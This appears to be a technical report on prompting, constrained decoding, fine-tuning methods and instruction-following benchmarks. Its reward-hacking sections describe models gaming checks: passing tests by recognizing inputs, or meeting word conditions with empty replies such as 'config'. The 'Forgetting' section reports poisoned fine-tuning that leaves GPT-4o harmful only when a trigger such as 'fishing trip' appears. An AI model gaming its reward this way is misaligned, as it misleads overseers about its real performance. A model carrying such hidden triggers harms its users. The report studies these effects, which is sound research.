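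Kunievsky and Evans tested five open models. In the two smallest, with three and eight billion weights, purpose explained about 20 percent of the variation in answers, and most of the rest came from differences between repeated answers. In the three larger models, with 12 to 70 billion weights, purpose explained about 50 percent. The larger models also responded more to changes in wording that shouldn't have mattered.

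The measure tests whether reworded prompts get similar answers, not whether those answers are equally good. For example, a model that doubled every grocery bill would leave the shares unchanged.

How much prompt wording affects stronger models depends on the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission test with no added prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a strict answer format. Leading models scored 97 to 99 percent in every condition. Each exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so there was little for the added wording to clarify.

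Judgment calls are less stable. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. It then reworded the system prompt three times without changing the rules or thresholds, and 11 to 16 percent of the labels changed. Some might also have changed on a second run with the original wording.

A deliberate search can find wording that lowers scores far more. Agrawal and colleagues had a program look for irrelevant additions that would reduce GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics while leaving the question and instructions intact. One prompt it found, which mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, lowered the score from 76 to 10 percent. Most responses ended with "<final answer>", the placeholder from the formatting instruction, instead of a number. The drop therefore shows a formatting failure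 and is little evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

### Automatic prompt optimization

Developers often revise a prompt after reading a handful of outputs. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls this "manual overfitting" because a prompt that works on the inputs the developer tried may fail on others. Automatic optimizers instead score prompts on many examples. One such optimizer is GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced.

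1. A developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a way to score the answers and a limit on the number of trial runs. GEPA reserves some of the examples for comparing prompts.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool of those it has kept. It chooses among prompts that hold the top score on at least one reserved example, and favors those that lead on more of them.
3. It runs this prompt on a few of the other examples and records the model's reasoning, the answers, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as an error message.
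4. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the reserved examples.

GEPA repeats the cycle from the second step until it reaches the limit, then returns the prompt with the highest average score. Keeping prompts that excel on only a few examples helps it avoid dead ends. With the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points across four tasks, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised its current best prompt.

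One of the systems optimized with GEPA answers questions by searching twice. Its starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a second search query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version was a page of advice. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question concerned the wider region, the model should search for the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the score on these questions rose from 38 to 69, and the average over six sets of tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. On five of the six, GEPA also beat a form of reinforcement learning that changed the weights of Qwen3 8B.

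A prompt optimizer improves whatever its score measures. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimizer GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Some of the gain came from matching the grader's format, because the new prompt required the model to print only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. A student who wanted to see the method would have preferred the old answers.

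Optimized prompts may also suit only the model they were made for, so a developer who switches models can't assume they will still work best. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimized for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than handwritten prompts. But Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points.

### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

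Some requirements are strict enough that developers want a guarantee that the model will meet them. *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 professionals at a large technology company in 2023 and collected 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. In many of these cases, software had to read the output. A program that expects the single word "Positive" may fail if the model adds an explanation. Most respondents were software engineers, so people who only chat with a model might want very different constraints.

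*Constrained decoding* can provide some of these guarantees. At each step, software works out which tokens the required format allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

P′(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a landlord's software asks a model whether a lease renews automatically and allows only "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.01. The other 0.96 goes to tokens the format forbids, perhaps the start of "It depends on whether the tenant gives notice." Dividing the two allowed probabilities by their sum, 0.04, turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. The software will probably record a plain "yes", which fits the required format even though the model put nearly all its probability on answers the format excluded.

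The table shows the main constraints respondents wanted and the share of cases for each. Some cases count under more than one heading. The last column follows from how constrained decoding works.

| Constraint | Share of cases | Can constrained decoding guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A format or template, such as a bulleted list | 26.1% | Yes, if exact rules can describe it |
| One choice from a fixed list | 23.9% | Yes, though the choice may be wrong |
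| Valid JSON | 16.4% | Yes, if the output isn't cut off |
| A target length | 16.4% | It can impose a limit, but the text may end badly |
| Leaving out certain terms or content | 8.2% | Only exact words |
| Staying grounded and truthful | 8.2% | No |
| A style, tone or persona | 6.7% | No |

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored form and content separately. Content errors remained after the structural failures were gone, even when the researchers ignored trivial differences such as a missing period in a company name. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema," where a schema describes the fields an answer must contain. A program that checks only the schema will accept such an answer.

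Forcing a model's output into a fixed format can also make the content worse. A small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema can leave no natural place for them. Large models can also do worse. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped some weaker models, but the first-try accuracy of Hermes 4, which has 405 billion weights, fell from 92.5 to 35.0 percent.

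A badly designed schema can also exclude correct answers. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the example of a model that wraps its JSON in the marks used to display code. If the schema forbids those marks, constrained decoding blocks the answer even if the developer would have accepted it. The developer can instead let the model write freely and use ordinary software to repair the format afterwards. Dingler describes this as a trade-off, since the model can reason without restriction but the software then has to force its answer into the required format.

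## Experiments on fine-tuning

### Training on demonstrations

Prompting requires repeating the instructions with every request, and the model is more likely to miss any one of them when the list is long. Fine-tuning trains a requirement into the model's weights, so the model should meet it without a reminder.

The simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning*. A developer collects typical prompts and pairs each one with a good answer, known as a demonstration. Training makes those answers more probable. The loss is the cross-entropy used in pretraining, but it counts only the tokens of the answers:

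loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is a token of a demonstration, and T is the total number of these tokens. Suppose a tenants' advice service pairs 100 leases with summaries that its staff wrote in plain language. After training on these pairs, the model should summarize a new lease in a similar style, even if the tenant doesn't ask for it. The model may also learn unintended habits. If all 100 summaries mention pets, its summary of a new lease may describe a pet clause that the lease doesn't contain.

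Developers often need few examples to fine-tune a model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, reports improvements from 50 to 100 examples and advises rethinking the task or the prompt if 50 good ones have no effect. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. A larger model can also write the examples for a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

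Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, give the rule as

W′ = W + BA

where W is one of the model's weight matrices and B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Their product has the same shape as W and can alter every entry, but only in patterns that eight columns and eight rows can produce. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. The developer can also remove the addition and get the original model back.

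### How InstructGPT learned from preferences

Demonstrations show a model what a good answer looks like, but not which of two imperfect answers is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, added that information. It established the method that developers now call RLHF for general instruction following. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

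1. The labelers wrote demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, some from its customers and some from the labelers, for supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

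A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and r is the score it gives an answer. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, it implies an 88 percent chance that a labeler would choose that answer, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

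In the third step, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first step. Training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is its probability under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, an answer that scores 2.0 but has become eight times as likely as it was at the start counts for only 0.96. An answer that scores 1.5 and is no more likely than before counts for the full 1.5.

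In 85 percent of comparisons, the labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion weights. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-size GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a document, the share of answers with invented content fell from 41 percent for GPT-3 to 21 percent for InstructGPT.

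OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model trained only on the labelers' demonstrations. The public collections favored tasks whose answers a program can easily grade, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

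### Whose preferences the model learned

The main results measure what the labelers preferred, but the labelers hadn't written the customers' prompts and had to infer what each customer wanted from the text alone. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that these inferences could be wrong. If the tenant's request had been among the prompts, a labeler would have ranked the summaries without knowing that she might move.

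The researchers also said that they had trained the model towards the preferences of a particular group, not human values in general. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The researchers influenced the rankings by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company chose those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

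Some evidence suggests that InstructGPT learned preferences shared by people beyond the 40 labelers who trained it. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. When OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the original labelers, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they had trained on. But the new labelers came from the same hiring companies, so their preferences are weak evidence of how well the model would suit a wider public.

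### What has replaced the 2022 recipe

Developers have since changed every step. Larger models now write many of the demonstrations, and AI feedback can stand in for human rankings. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers directly, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)])

where w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so the formula implies a 50 percent chance that people prefer w. Suppose training then doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. With β at 1, the implied chance rises to 80 percent. With β at 0.1 it rises only to 53 percent, so training pushes the model further from where it began.

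DPO is simpler because the model doesn't have to write and score new answers during training. For the same reason, the model gets no feedback on mistakes that don't appear in the pairs. DPO still depends on people's comparisons, so pooling the choices of people with different needs remains a problem.

Another approach replaces the reward model with a program. The language model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The program can compare a mathematical result with a known answer or run tests on code. Developers also use these *verifiable rewards* to train models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

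These methods are now standard products. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (March 2026) announced supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning for a dozen more open models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced another service, which lets customers score answers with fixed rules or an AI judge. The 66 percent figure is the seller's own and depends on the tasks and graders Amazon chose.

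### Reward hacking

A program applies the same checks to every answer, however confident the answer sounds, but it checks only what its programmer thought to include. *Reward hacking* means raising the score used in training without doing better at the intended task. Suppose the advice service gives a point to any summary under 150 words that contains the figures $1,400 and $2,800 and the renewal deadline. A bare list of those three items would earn the point, though a tenant couldn't tell what the figures were for. Similarly, a coding model can pass tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

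Reward models learned from people have weaknesses too. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told the labelers to reward humility, and they suspected that the reward model had come to score hedged answers higher in general, but they didn't test this. RLHF can also make wrong answers more convincing, which raises their score if the labelers don't notice the mistakes.

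The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits reward hacking by reducing the reward for answers that model would be unlikely to give. It applies to unusually good answers as well as those that exploit the score, so a strong penalty also blocks real improvements.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

The InstructGPT experiment included an early comparison with prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before a request, would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The best text they found narrowed the gap, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 percent of the time. GPT-3 was a base model, however, so its prompt had to substitute for training that today's chatbots have already had.

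Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on models that already followed instructions. They wanted answers that would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles, then rephrased the answers in a conversational tone. One began, "Well, the pool closed down in 1967." The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with one billion weights on up to 9,000 of these pairs, and also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini.

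They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 76, while text with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 38. Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60. The untrained models consistently fell short, even when a system prompt asked for a conversational tone. After training on just 100 examples, the Llama model reached that score in more than 90 percent of its answers under most settings.

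The result is convincing for this measure but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Marquardt and Brule kept only training answers that scored at least 75, so the same formula selected the training text and later graded the model. A string of short, meaningless words would pass that formula, and no listeners judged whether the answers sounded natural. The researchers did check that the content stayed close to the reference answers. They work at the company Restack and recommend fine-tuning for commercial products, so they may have a business interest in the result.

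*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) reports an even larger advantage for fine-tuning, but the evidence is weaker. Raja and Vats tested three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on labeling film reviews as positive or negative. The fine-tuned models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 54 percent for models given examples in the prompt. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the prompted models had learned almost nothing from the examples. Current models are much better at using examples in a prompt, so the size of this gap doesn't carry over to them.

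Prompting can also outperform fine-tuning. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA's prompts beat reinforcement learning on most tasks. Those tasks depended on following a good procedure, such as knowing what to search for next, which a page of written advice can explain. A conversational tone is harder to put into rules but easy to show in examples. This difference may explain why different methods did better in different studies, but the studies also varied in the models they used and the effort put into the prompts.

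None of these comparisons includes a leading model from late 2026. Those models follow long prompts better than the small ones in these studies, which probably reduces the benefit of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still helps a service that handles many similar requests, because it allows shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster replies.

### Whether fine-tuning teaches style or knowledge

Small training sets can work even though a hundred examples seem too few to teach a language model much about the world. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that models acquire almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers as good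 as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

InstructGPT offers some support for this view. More than 96 percent of its fine-tuning data was in English, yet it could follow some instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the behavior, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, GPT-3 must have learned French in pretraining, and fine-tuning made that ability easier to use.

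Han and colleagues describe two later studies that are consistent with these findings. One found that training on instructions may add no knowledge and can even damage what the model already has. The other examined the internal workings of models and found that this training helped them recognize instructions and apply existing knowledge to the user's task. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on hidden knowledge also showed that a model can contain more correct answers than it gives, so there is existing knowledge for training to bring out.

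In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it became more likely to give wrong answers to other questions. One explanation is that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to make other baseless statements.

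The *LIMA* view also doesn't hold for every amount of data. OpenAI fine-tuned Codex on a huge collection of public code, and it then solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with a single attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. That is hard to describe as a change of style. But training on so much text resembles further pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred examples can teach a new skill.

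Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own answers, so the model can improve at problems for which nobody has written a demonstration. But the model has to succeed occasionally before training can make success more common, so it must have some of the ability at the start.

For the advice service, this evidence favors fine-tuning for the plain style of its summaries and putting facts, such as those in the lease or a new housing law, in the prompt. Documents in the prompt are also easier to update. If the law changed the notice period, a fine-tuned model would keep giving the old one until someone retrained it.

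### Forgetting and other side effects

Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step of training. The model then did better than GPT-3 on a sentence-completion test, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't fully reverse the losses, and it greatly reduced the model's reward.

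A developer who tests only the intended task won't see such losses. Marquardt and Brule found no decline in content, but their test questions came from the same set as the training questions. A voice assistant trained this way might have become worse at arithmetic or writing code without this showing in its test scores.

Earlier work had shown that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, without being asked to, in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless training data removes the problem or hides it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other recipes were safe.

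The resulting model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions and scored as high as before on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful. A similar pattern appeared when the training data was 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations. Less than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were harmful, compared with 22.3 percent when a system prompt asked for answers written as code. Fine-tuning a model on as many as 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect.

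Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and few businesses would train a model on poisoned recipes. A more realistic danger is a modest number of bad examples in a large dataset, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem. Developers should therefore test a fine-tuned model on requests that resemble its training data as well as on general ones. The lease service, for instance, should try questions about mortgages and neighbors along with a standard safety test.

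### Which models developers can still fine-tune

Few outside developers can fine-tune the newest models at all. The table shows what four groups of models offered in late 2026.

| Models | What outside developers can fine-tune | Newer models without this option |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | GPT-4.1 family, for some existing customers | GPT-6 family |
| Google's Gemini | Gemini 3.8 Flash and some earlier Flash models | Gemini 4 family |
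| Anthropic's Claude | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Later Claude models |
| Open models, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss | Any version they can download | None |

Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, but had announced none for the Gemini 4 models by November 23. In September, Google Cloud announced that customers can also train some Gemini models by reinforcement learning, with rewards from their own Python code or from another model. This option was still in preview, a stage before full release. The only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

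A developer may therefore have to choose between an older model fine-tuned for the task and a newer one with a good prompt. The newer model may do better even on that task, so the useful comparison for the fine-tuned model is with the best prompted model available, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned versions of a closed model also stop working when the company retires the original. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new training jobs. It recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement, which customers will have to adapt by prompting.

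Google's customers faced a similar gap earlier in 2026. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer said that a live product relied on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17, and the developer couldn't yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. Google Cloud opened a limited preview of fine-tuning for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on May 20 and added Gemini 3.5 Flash on June 22, five days after the planned shutdown. A developer in this position can reuse the training examples but has to pay for another training run and test the new model from the beginning.

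## Benchmarks of meeting stated requirements

### Grading by program

Benchmarks of instruction following are easiest to grade when a short program can check the conditions in each prompt. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its roughly 500 prompts use 25 types of condition, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear at least three times. Zhou and colleagues chose to grade with programs because human graders are slow and expensive, and LLM judges may be biased.

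IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. For the strict score, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also checks versions with the first or last line and some formatting marks removed, so an otherwise correct answer can pass even if it opens with "Sure, here is your summary".

Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, so it no longer separates them. By mid-2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80 percent. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of condition, and notes that at least one developer had generated training prompts from the same list. The paper introduces IFBench, a benchmark with 58 other types of condition, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet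 scored below 50 percent on it. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard conditions, so some of the drop must come from difficulty, and the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores overstates the overfitting.

### Grading by rubric

Requirements such as a friendly tone need a rubric and an LLM judge. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. One such rubric, for a request about hiking in the Ozarks, has seven questions, including whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from the previous answer.

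An answer passes AdvancedIF only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 did best, with 77.9 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7 percent. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these models would probably score higher on ordinary requests.

### How small failure rates add up

If a model meets each of k requirements with probability q, and its failures are independent, then

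P(all k met) = q^k

A model with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of ten requirements meets them all only 60 percent of the time. It would need a 99.5 percent chance on each to meet them all 95 percent of the time. If the chance on each is 90 percent, the chance of meeting them all falls below half at seven requirements, as it did for GPT-5.5 in Vasileva's experiment.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested how failures add up over a conversation. They took topics from existing prompts and had an LLM write conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three conditions from IFBench worked into them. The model under test wrote only the last answer, which had to meet every condition. To ensure the conditions could be met, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts. A second set of tasks used rubrics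 with a median of six items.

The benchmark tested five closed models from Anthropic and Google, and nine open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. It did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven models passed, and the average for all 14.

| Model | All program-checked tasks | With one condition | With three conditions | Rubric tasks |
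|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 59.3 | 31.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 44.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 40.7 | 15.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 38.6 | 13.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 12.1 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 10.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 55.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 25.1 | 33.4 | 12.5 | 64.5 |

Most models' pass rates with three conditions were about a third of their pass rates with one, whether they started high or low. The two Gemini models kept about half. Models met each condition about as often when there were three as when there was one, so the drop came from having more chances to fail. They also met conditions from the first message as often as recent ones, so forgetting earlier messages doesn't explain the drop.

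The models did better than the formula predicts, by about three points with two conditions and six with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to failures clustering in hard tasks, which leaves more of the other tasks free of any failure. The formula may be too optimistic for very long lists, because Yang and colleagues found that each requirement also becomes less likely to be met as the list grows.

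The comparison between open and closed models is uneven because the closed models could reason before answering, while nearly all the open ones had reasoning switched off. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, above Claude Opus 4.6's, but made its responses several times longer.

Many of these conditions also require precision that users rarely need. In one task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The low scores show that models have weak control over the exact form of their text, which matters when software has to read it, but they are poor evidence of how often a model ignores typical requests. On the rubric tasks, whose items are closer to ordinary requests, models met 90.6 percent of individual items.

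### How reliable LLM judges are

Rubric scores depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same answers, a model's score varied by five to nine points between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest. All three ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, so rubric scores are better for comparing models under one judge than for measuring how good any one model is.

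The judges agreed less on individual items than the raw figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict 94.5 percent of the time, but they both passed about 90 percent of items, so they would have agreed about 85 percent of the time by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement between one pair of judges, corrected for chance, is (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The other two pairs agreed less, at 0.57 and 0.53.

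Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so their verdicts need to be checked against human labels. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labeled 305 answers, of which 78 failed the criterion. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, passed 68 of those 78 when it saw the whole document and 45 when it saw only the passage that the criterion applied to. Because most answers pass, a judge this lenient can agree with people most of the time and still miss more than half of the failures.

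Training the judge and wording the criteria carefully both help the judge agree with people. He and colleagues trained a Llama 4 Maverick judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI test each criterion. The expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. After the expert rewrote the criterion to define alliteration more narrowly, the judge gave the right verdict on both versions.

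### Compliance without an answer

A program that checked length perfectly would still pass the 150-word lease summary that stated none of the lease's terms. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave leading models requests from IFBench with and without the added conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request, without its condition, with a full explanation that three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model replied, "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges rated this reply 2.00, but the checking program gave it full credit.

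Among the models tested, those that met more conditions tended to give worse answers to the underlying request. All the models answered well without the conditions, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. This affects published rankings, because Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, measures instruction following only by how often models meet IFBench's conditions.

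Some loss of quality comes from the condition itself. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, which could hardly be a good recipe. The judges in Yoon and colleagues' experiment rated how well each answer served the request alone, so they would mark down even the best possible such recipe. But an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so DeepSeek's failure was avoidable.

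Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the two things an answer has to do. Let x be the request, c the conditions and y the answer. Then

P(y | x, c) = P(c | y, x) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the conditions. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which should be higher for a real answer than for a string of digits. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A program that checks conditions measures only the first factor.

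The second factor is a rough stand-in for quality. Each added token lowers the probability of the whole text, so a few stray digits can be more probable than a long, careful explanation. Yoon and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token, although this averaging isn't part of the formula. Even with the average, a probable answer may be false, such as a popular mistake about deposits.

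### Training on the check alone

Using these programs as training rewards can teach a model to meet the stated requirements without answering the question. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights this way, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6 percent, but its score on a general test of chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required several unrelated keywords. The sample answer repeated the keywords over and over.

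Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training in five set-ups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose conditions the models met rose from 27 to 45 percent, while response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. For example, when a user asked what a piece of code did and said that no word should appear more than five times, the trained model answered only "config".

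An LLM judge rated the quality, and such judges tend to favor longer answers. Since this training made answers shorter, that preference may explain part of the measured drop, though it can't explain answers like "config".

Their correction, CALIF, adds a rough measure of whether the model is still answering the request:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the conditions and once without.
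2. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The score of the answer written with the conditions becomes a lower bound, and the score of the other becomes an upper bound.
3. During training, the model writes new answers. A program calculates the share of conditions each one meets, and the frozen copy scores the answer in the same way as before.
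4. An answer below the lower bound earns only the share of conditions it met. Between the bounds it earns a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it met at least one condition. Above the upper bound it earns nothing.

Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.8, and three answers meet every condition. A string of digits scoring −5 earns 1.0, a proper explanation scoring −1.2 earns 1.1, and a phrase repeated for a whole page, scoring −0.3, earns zero. The 0.1 bonus is small, but training can still favor the explanation over the digits because it compares answers to the same prompt with one another.

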